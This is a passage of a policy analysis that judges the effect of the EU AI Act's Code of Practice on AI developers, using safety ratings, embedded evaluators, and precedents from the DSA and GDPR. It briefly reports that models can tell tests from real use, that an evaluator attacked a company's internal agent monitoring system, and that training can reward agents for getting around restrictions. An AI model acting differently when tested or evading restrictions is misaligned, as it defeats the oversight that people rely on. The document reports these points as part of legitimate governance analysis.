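Companies already had capability thresholds, tests and planned safeguards, and the Code largely formalized these practices. Its commitments went beyond what most of them had promised on unknown risks, estimates of harm and independent oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that industry helped to shape the Code, which may also explain some of the overlap.

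The baseline may already include some effect of the law. Companies had known about the Act since 2024, and preparing for it might explain part of Meta's rise from 14% to 22%. But many of them had also promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. SaferAI also changed its method. In 2024 it considered everything a company had published, and in 2025 only the safety policy.

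### What have later ratings found?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded against fixed standards, with 4.0 points for an A and none for an F, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33.

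The previous edition came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Since then, four of the eight have fallen by at least part of a grade, three have kept their grade, and Meta, the company that refused the Code, has risen.

The letter grades make these changes look larger than they are. OpenAI scored 2.28 and dropped from C+ to C, but 2.3 would have kept it at C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel, so a company's grade could fall even if its practices stayed the same.

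The institute's underlying findings are more useful than its grades. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety policies as European and American deadlines approached, but says these policies have "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

Testing had weaknesses that matter under the Code. No company had run a human uplift trial, like the hypothetical developer's biological test, on the flagship model the institute examined. Almost none had independent experts review their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for a period.

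The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The Code is a partial replacement for the three of these companies that signed it. They have promised the Commission to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, although the ratings cannot show whether they keep that promise.

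*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how much companies tell the public. Each of 13 companies received one point for each of 100 kinds of information it disclosed, such as the sources of training data or the rules for using a model. Two researchers scored every item separately and then settled their disagreements. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

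This decline provides little evidence about the effect of the EU rules, because the researchers and companies prepared most of the material in May and June 2025, before the duties began, although companies could add to it until September. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also changed the indicators and set a higher standard. Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, had disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer did so.

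Only IBM and Writer publicly disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Under the Code, signatories record this figure and the AI Office can request it, so a company can keep its commitment without publishing the figure and get no point for it in Stanford University's (2025) study. The study concludes that a company's own priorities explain its transparency better than industry-wide incentives do. This finding describes companies just as the duties were starting, and repeating the study with the same indicators would show whether the law has changed it.

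The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, describes two developments that affect how to read the other reports, although it gives no scores itself. According to the report, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing also became less reliable because more models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. A company might therefore run more tests than it did in 2024 and still learn less from them.

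### Do signatories do better than other companies?

None of these studies scores companies against the final Code, but two of them allow a rough comparison by signature:

| Company | Position on the Code | Safety policy, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 20% | 2.01 |
| Mistral | Signed | None published | 0.33 |
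| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | 16% | 0.65 |
| Meta | Refused | 21% | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No public position | None published | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | None published | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | None published | 0.47 |

In the Safety Index, the four full signatories average 1.82, Meta has 1.32 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The signatories' higher average depends heavily on which companies are in the group. Without Mistral, it would be 2.32. If Meta had signed and Mistral had refused, the gap between the signatories and the refuser would have been far wider, even with no change in either company's safety.

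The safety policies show even less of a pattern. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, and higher than Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed and each scored 18%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the transparency study. Wan and colleagues trace most of the difference to information about how people may use the models, which has little to do with how a company tests for dangerous abilities. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which were among the largest drops.

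Self-selection is probably the biggest problem with the comparison. Anthropic already had the best safety policy in SaferAI's ratings before the duties began, so its lead in 2026 can hardly be a result of signing. A company that already does much of what the Code requires gives up less by signing it, so signatories would tend to score higher even if the Code had no effect.

The Safety Index is also slightly circular, because it gives companies some credit for signing the Code. Signing is one of its ten indicators on information sharing, and the grading sheets list the Code's commitments next to some of the other indicators, though the experts did not have to follow those lists.

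Confidentiality further weakens the comparison. Mistral got an F for its safety policy because it has not published one, but it may have given the AI Office a Framework, which the Code seldom requires a company to publish. Similarly, a developer that used to publish a 40-page account of its tests might now send the AI Office a 200-page Model Report and publish only a five-page summary. Its practice may have improved a great deal, but a rater who saw only the summary would lower its score.

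The comparison with Meta has a different weakness, because the Act applies to Meta too. A gap between Meta and the signatories would show at most what the Code adds to the law. The Act might even have caused Meta's better grade, if the company wrote a fuller safety policy to defend its own way of complying.

The Chinese companies are also an imperfect comparison group, because they have their own rules at home, including a duty to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect that regulation. The companies also publish less in the forms that Western raters look for.

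Whistleblowing policies allow a more specific test, since the Code gives publishing one as an example of a healthy risk culture. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing rules out of ten, checking them against 29 items drawn partly from the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Mistral, a full signatory, got 0.5, the same as Alibaba.

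Even a good mark is based only on the written rules. OpenAI received its 5.4 about four months before it dismissed three safety researchers, and the mark doesn't show whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

### The evaluators who moved in

In autumn 2026, two companies let outsiders work much more closely with them. One of them, Anthropic, announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

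OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Letting outside evaluators work inside the company may turn out to be the most important change in practice since the duties began. An evaluator who gets a model for a week before release can test it, but one who works inside the company can also see how staff use a model before its release, which warnings they discuss and how they decide what to report. These areas are close to the gaps that the Safety Index found in June, when outsiders rarely reviewed the companies' own evaluations and internal use went largely unexamined.

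In both arrangements, the company chose the evaluators, and OpenAI's agreed scope could leave out the subject that most needs attention. METR takes part in both, so an error in its methods could mislead people about two of the leading developers at once. As of December 2026, neither company had published results early enough for anyone to judge how much difference the new arrangements make.

The EU rules are a plausible cause but probably not the main one. The Code requires outside evaluation in most cases, but not that companies give evaluators desks and staff accounts. Both announcements came within four months of the Hugging Face breach, which METR had already helped to investigate. OpenAI also had reason to set out what evaluators may see, because the dismissals had made contact with METR a subject of public dispute.

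Outside access had also been growing before this. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had earlier reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their safeguards, and the testers' findings helped strengthen them. The October arrangement looks like a large expansion of this kind of access.

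The Commission may have added some pressure. Anthropic made its announcement a day after Euronews reported the Commission's investigation, but one day is too short to negotiate such an agreement. The August requests, which covered outside evaluators' access, could have had more influence, though it is not publicly known whether Anthropic received one.

In this case the companies may be influencing the regulator more than the reverse. On 27 November, after both announcements, the Commission asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations. The Code calls for evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so if two leading developers show that the arrangement works, the AI Office could start asking the others why they don't use it.

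### Which changes can the EU take credit for?

The case for crediting the EU is strongest when no other law asks for a change and the timing fits an EU deadline. By that test, the main changes described so far come out very differently:

| Change | Connection with the EU rules | Other likely causes | Case for crediting the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes training-data summaries in July 2026 | The Act requires them, on an EU template | Pressure from journalists and campaigners | Strong |
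| Anthropic and OpenAI add harmful manipulation to their compliance documents | The Code requires it and California's law does not | Growing concern about AI persuasion | Fairly strong |
| Companies publish fuller safety policies | The Code requires a Framework but seldom its publication | California's law, which requires publication | Moderate |
| OpenAI rebuilds its response to incidents | Signatories must track and report serious incidents | The Hugging Face breach | Weak |
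| Anthropic and OpenAI take in embedded evaluators | The Code requires outside evaluators, but not embedded ones | The breach, the dismissals and earlier work with METR | Weak |

The training-data summaries are the clearest case of a change in practice, because OpenAI published them just before fines became possible. These summaries show the public what went into a model but do little to make it safer.

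Harmful manipulation is closer to risk management. The Safety Index noted that Meta had carried out more evaluations than before but had left out manipulation. We would expect this if the Code had made the difference, although a single company is weak evidence. The change on paper is also larger than the known change in testing, since OpenAI's public document sets no risk tiers for manipulation.

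American state laws are the main alternative explanation for developers' fuller public policies. California's SB 53 carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois have also passed laws. Anthropic published its compliance framework a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than this framework, so their score does not cover the document that most clearly resulted from legislation.

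The Californian and European rules can also reinforce each other. A company that has to write down its risk assessment for the EU can publish much of the same text in California with little extra work. If either law disappeared, the company might keep most of the document, so it makes little sense to estimate precisely how much each law contributed.

Public pressure and older legal agreements explain some changes that look like compliance with the Code. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board on 9 September 2026. The Code has rules on board oversight, but *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, points out that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director of this kind within a year, and that the deadline was about six weeks away. The site also suspects that the uproar over Hugging Face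 influenced the timing.

The breach is the best explanation for OpenAI's new incident procedures. The reporting duty had applied for almost a year when staff let the June test continue, but the new procedures followed within weeks of the attack. The duty alone had evidently not been enough to produce those changes, although enforcement had not yet begun.

The AI Office could provide much better evidence than any of these ratings. It knows which signatories sent their Model Reports on time, how many reports include outside evaluations and whether safety margins have grown. It could publish these figures each year without naming companies or revealing their secrets, and raters could then compare them with the public record.

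## Does compliance work sharpen or displace judgment about risk?

Many of the people who judge risk at a developer also do its compliance work. The evaluators who test a model also write up the results, and the executives who decide on a release also approve the Model Report. Compliance can improve their judgment by making them explain it, or displace it by leaving them too little time to think about risk.

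### How the duties can sharpen judgment

The Code makes a company write down its limits before it knows the result. Because the hypothetical developer had set a 20% limit on hacking, its executives had to discuss whether a three-point margin was sufficient four weeks before the launch, when they would otherwise have argued about whether the model seemed dangerous.

Writing a risk down doesn't make a company act on it, though. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's first four annual reports identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but the risk stayed largely unchanged throughout. If the Commission is right, the reports did little to protect users but helped show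 that Meta knew about the problem.

OpenAI had signed the Code almost a year before the Hugging Face breach and had already promised to assign ownership of systemic risk, yet the warnings before the breach reached different teams. A named owner should help in such cases, but can connect the warnings only if staff know which ones to pass on.

The duties also give safety staff a legal argument. A Chief Risk Officer who wants ten more days of testing can cite the required safety margin and the possible fine, and so depends less on the goodwill of the people planning the launch. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this works, because companies don't usually disclose when safety staff win a dispute. David Robinson's account of rushed launches suggests that any such legal backing had not slowed OpenAI enough to satisfy him.

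Finally, the company has to show its reasoning to an outsider, who can reject it, as happened in Pornhub's independent audit under the DSA. Pornhub had refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused, but the AI Office has an advantage over an auditor because the Commission can order a company to change its model.

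### How the duties can displace it

A candid document gives a regulator more to question, so a company may prefer one that is complete but says little about its own part in the risk. In its 2024 DSA assessment, X wrote that many harms on its service were extensions of offline risks and that bad actors might stay a step ahead. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) interprets this as shifting responsibility from the platform to its abusers. EPD, a group that studies how platforms affect democracy, found the same tendency across the reports published in November 2025. An AI developer could similarly write ten pages about malicious hackers and one paragraph about how its own training rewards agents for getting around restrictions.

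Authority can also shift to lawyers, who already control changes to OpenAI's regulatory framework, although there is no public evidence that they now decide on releases. The danger is that staff will neglect the voluntary policy because they think only the enforceable document matters.

Compliance work can take evaluators' time away from testing. Suppose the hypothetical developer has six evaluators for 20 business days before a release, or 120 person-days. If they spend 30 of those on the evidence log, the samples for the AI Office and the lawyers' questions, they lose a quarter of their testing time. Some of that work would improve the tests, since choosing samples means rereading what the model did, but copying the same results into three formats would not.

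Robinson's 12 launch reports in three and a half years average one every three and a half months. OpenAI began publishing such reports voluntarily, so the EU rules add to this workload but did not create it.

The last concern is that the rules lock in testing methods that soon become outdated. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test that worked in 2024 may now make a model look safer than it is. The Code largely avoids this problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations instead of listing particular tests. It also requires a company to update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine the validity of its evaluations.

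Standard methods could still come from the regulator. In 2025, the AI Office planned a tender worth about €9 million for technical help, including a "reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessment", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A template would make companies easier to compare. It would also show them what the Office expects them to report, and risks the template omits may get less attention.

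### When structures become proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in American employment law. The law banned discrimination without specifying how employers should prevent it, so employers created grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Over time, lawyers and judges began to accept these structures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, even when the structures did little to prevent discrimination. This is symbolic compliance, part of a wider process Edelman called "legal endogeneity", in which organisations' own practices shape what the law comes to mean.

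*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over that period. They were most likely to defer when the people suing had little power, and when the case depended on something inside the organisation that a judge could not observe.

Under Measure 8.1, a company is presumed to comply with the measure if it follows the Code's example of how to divide responsibility, which comes close to writing this deference into the rules. A company could fill every post and hold every meeting without changing any of its model releases.

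Other parts of the Code discourage symbolic compliance. It requires companies to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Because the presumption covers only that one measure, a company with a perfect organisation chart could still breach Article 55 if its risk assessment is poor.

Edelman's two conditions help predict where the AI Office is most likely to accept structures as proof. The first mostly does not apply, since the Commission has far more power than a dismissed employee. The second condition applies because officials cannot directly observe how dangerous a model is. Where they cannot easily repeat a company's tests, as with tests for biological weapons risks, they might settle for evidence that the company consulted qualified people.

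Edelman's critics think that turning law into management routines doesn't always do harm. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) makes this point about the workplace, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) examines when symbolic structures might be effective. For AI developers, a plausible answer is that a structure works when it regularly produces information that managers would rather not have. An anonymous survey that finds staff are afraid to raise concerns would pass this test, but a yearly email about the whistleblower policy would not.

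### Who shaped the Code?

In Edelman's account, organisations influence the meaning of a law after it passes. AI companies also helped draft the Code. Thirteen experts led the work, with feedback from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that large technology companies had better access to the drafting than everyone else. Model providers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, and US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them only minor changes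 were still possible.

The Commission maintained that all participants had equal opportunities to engage. The separate workshops make that hard to accept, although there was good reason to consult the few companies that would have to carry out the measures. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* says the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

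The clearest sign of influence is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording in lobby papers to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same text, but it doesn't prove that they caused the change. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too, so the chairs had a legal reason to make discrimination optional.

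The evidence of lobbying is less relevant to the rest of the safety chapter. A participant from an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft weakened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts". Mishcon de Reya found that the final text replaced some soft wording with firmer obligations, which partly reversed that change.

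The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman, alleging that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the firms, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant in French companies. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written feedback. That gave them some influence over what the chairs read, but there is no evidence that they used it to help a client.

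Companies had leverage mainly because they could refuse to sign. A civil society participant said the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters had to offer enough to get signatures. Meta refused anyway, which suggests the final text did not give the largest companies everything they wanted.

### Were flexible commitments a mistake?

The final Code contains no performance indicators, meaning figures that every signatory would calculate and report the same way. Without them, a company can describe its testing as state of the art and leave officials to work out whether it tested more or less than its competitors. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that giving providers wide discretion and letting industry help set the standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

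The chairs defended the chapter as the best framework of its kind, while acknowledging "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. The main argument for flexibility is in the text they drafted: finding the most effective safety methods is an evolving challenge, and companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently by other means should be recognized. The chairs also wanted regular reviews of the chapter and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately.

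Industry also wanted flexibility, though its reasons were more self-interested. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that the draft risked "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

The chairs' argument is convincing for test methods. If the Code had required 500 hours of adversarial testing, a company could have hired inexperienced testers and met the target without learning much. It is less convincing for facts that stay useful when methods change. The Code could have required every company to report how many days outside evaluators had, how many of their recommendations it rejected, and how many near misses it recorded. Officials could use these numbers to decide what to investigate, though the numbers would not prove that a model was safe.

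### What platforms' risk assessments became

The DSA is the closest precedent, because it also requires companies to assess systemic risks that the law defines only broadly. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined three rounds of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X from 2023 to 2025, focusing on fundamental rights. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) reports that the review found some progress, but that the assessments, often longer than 100 pages, still relied on vague statements, irrelevant metrics and unsupported claims. Comparing two sets of reports, EPD likewise found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

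The companies' scales were also hard to compare. According to Watolla, Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. In 2024, Facebook rated the risk before safeguards at tier 5 for child sexual abuse material, tier 4 for hate speech and tier 2 for breaches of intellectual property. After safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2. The safeguards may have been that effective, but a reader would need evidence to distinguish this result from one chosen in advance.

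Watolla criticises the board of national regulators for summarising the platforms' safeguards in its first joint overview without judging whether they worked, and for declining to identify even good practices.

In May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products diligently, RTP reported in *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026). According to *EU verhängt 200-Millionen-Euro-Strafe gegen Temu* (Chris, 2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied too heavily on general information about online trade. The Commission looked at how often shoppers might come across problematic goods and concluded that Temu had significantly underestimated the risk.

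Temu then agreed to analyse the risks of its own platform and to use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures worked (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). Three weeks later, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Temu had labelled toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but had not prioritised them for physical checks (The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026)). If the finding stands, Temu's assessment had identified the dangerous categories, but the people choosing which products to inspect did not use it.

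Some of the 2026 reports contain new thinking. Scott and Jahangir found that Snapchat had added the risks of children under 13 using the app and of criminals recruiting minors. Google added the risks of people turning to AI about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Most companies compared their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which suggests that specific guidance changes what companies examine. Such guidance may also lead them to examine mainly what it mentions.

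Two lessons from the DSA apply to AI developers. Companies that design their own scales tend to produce assessments that outsiders can't compare, and reports change little until a regulator checks them against what the company does. But DSA reports and audits are public, so campaigners can find weaknesses that the Commission missed, while most Model Reports stay confidential. The AI Office does, however, get test methods and random samples that the public DSA reports lack.

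The harms differ too. The Commission can look for unsafe toys on Temu because they are already on sale, but it cannot wait for several biological attacks to find out whether a developer underestimated the risk. It would have to rely on tests, near misses and the quality of the developer's reasoning, which leave more room for a persuasive document to influence its judgment.

### What happened to privacy law

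Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, describes how symbolic compliance develops inside companies. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argued that training sessions, audits and paper trails were replacing real protection. He drew on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software.

Waldman traces this to two features of the law. Some terms, such as "privacy by design", are so vague that companies can establish their own interpretation before a court or regulator rules. Other requirements are clear but mainly procedural, so software can generate the necessary records whether or not anyone's data is safer. He also found that some professionals took "risk" to mean the company's risk of a fine or lawsuit rather than the risk of harm to the people whose data it held. He acknowledged that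 many others worked hard to protect consumers.

The same confusion could easily arise over systemic risk. When the hypothetical developer's model scores 17% against a limit of 20%, a team worried about a fine would write a better explanation of the margin, while a team worried about hackers would improve the safeguards. Both could honestly report that they had reduced the risk, although the first team would have reduced only the risk of a fine.

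*Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* shows why a regulator should not rely on what companies write about their own practices. The study examined how more than 2,500 apps in Spain's Google Play store responded after the EU's highest court struck down, in 2020, an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. The researchers compared the apps' privacy policies with where the apps actually sent data and found discrepancies. They argue that studies based on companies' own reports may systematically understate non-compliance.

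For AI models, the equivalent would be to compare a Model Report with the model's behaviour and the company's logs. The AI Office is better placed to do this than privacy regulators, who oversee millions of organisations. In the statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, the chairs said they drafted the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Officials could read every report from a group that small and test the most worrying models.

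But Waldman's point about early interpretations applies strongly. Until the Commission issues its first decision on a breach of Article 55, companies' own readings of "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" safeguards will be the working standard. Each year those readings go unchallenged, a stricter one becomes harder to impose.

### What does compliance cost?

There appears to be no sound public estimate of what the systemic-risk duties cost a frontier developer. Figures for the Act as a whole would not help much, because most of its rules concern AI systems rather than models. A rough calculation can still show which companies would notice the cost.

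Suppose a developer employs 20 people on compliance at $300,000 a year each, or $6 million in total. Training the model in the earlier compute example takes 8,000 chips about 40 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $15 million, so a year of compliance would cost 40% as much as the training. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP at the same efficiency would cost about $1.4 billion, and the same team would add less than half a percent.

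Money is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint for the largest developers. They have more reason to worry about launching late and about compliance taking up the time of their few experienced evaluators. A smaller company just above the threshold could find the cost a serious burden, even with the Code's allowances for small firms. The chairs warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, which would extend duties designed for a handful of rich companies to many with much less money.

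### Signs that the work has substance

Both careful and careless companies can produce well-written documents. More useful evidence of care would be an action or admission that puts the company at a disadvantage, because a company interested only in paperwork would try to avoid it.

| Sign | What it costs the company | Visible to the public by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| It delays a release to reduce a risk | Sales, and perhaps its lead over competitors | Rarely, because companies seldom explain their release dates |
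| It changes safeguards because of a test or incident | Engineering work and complaints from users | Partly, as with the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's new monitoring |
| Its yearly review finds that it broke its Framework | A written record of its own failure | No, because the Code does not require publication |
| It reports near misses | Embarrassment and more questions | Partly, through voluntary disclosures after the Hugging Face breach |
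| It raises its own estimate of a risk | A harder case for the next release | Occasionally, as when Anthropic raised its alignment risk from very low to low |

If a company delayed a launch to finish its documents, the delay would be evidence of substantive work on risk only if the company also used the time to test the model or improve its safeguards. The AI Office could check this by comparing the version the company first proposed to release with the one it released.

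Changes to safeguards are the best public evidence currently available, but they are weak evidence of the EU's influence when they follow a public embarrassment, as OpenAI's did. Stronger evidence would be a safeguard that a company added because its own safety margin was too small, before anything had gone wrong.

Adherence reviews could soon give officials, at least, better evidence. Signatories that launched systemic-risk models in autumn 2025 should have completed their first review by now. A company that changes its models every few weeks and finds no lapse in a year has either unusually good discipline or a weak review. The Office could ask how the reviewers looked for lapses.

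Near-miss counts need similar care, because a company that searches harder will find more. If one developer reports 40 and a similar one reports none, the second probably deserves closer inspection. Penalising the first for its higher number would give both a reason to stop looking.
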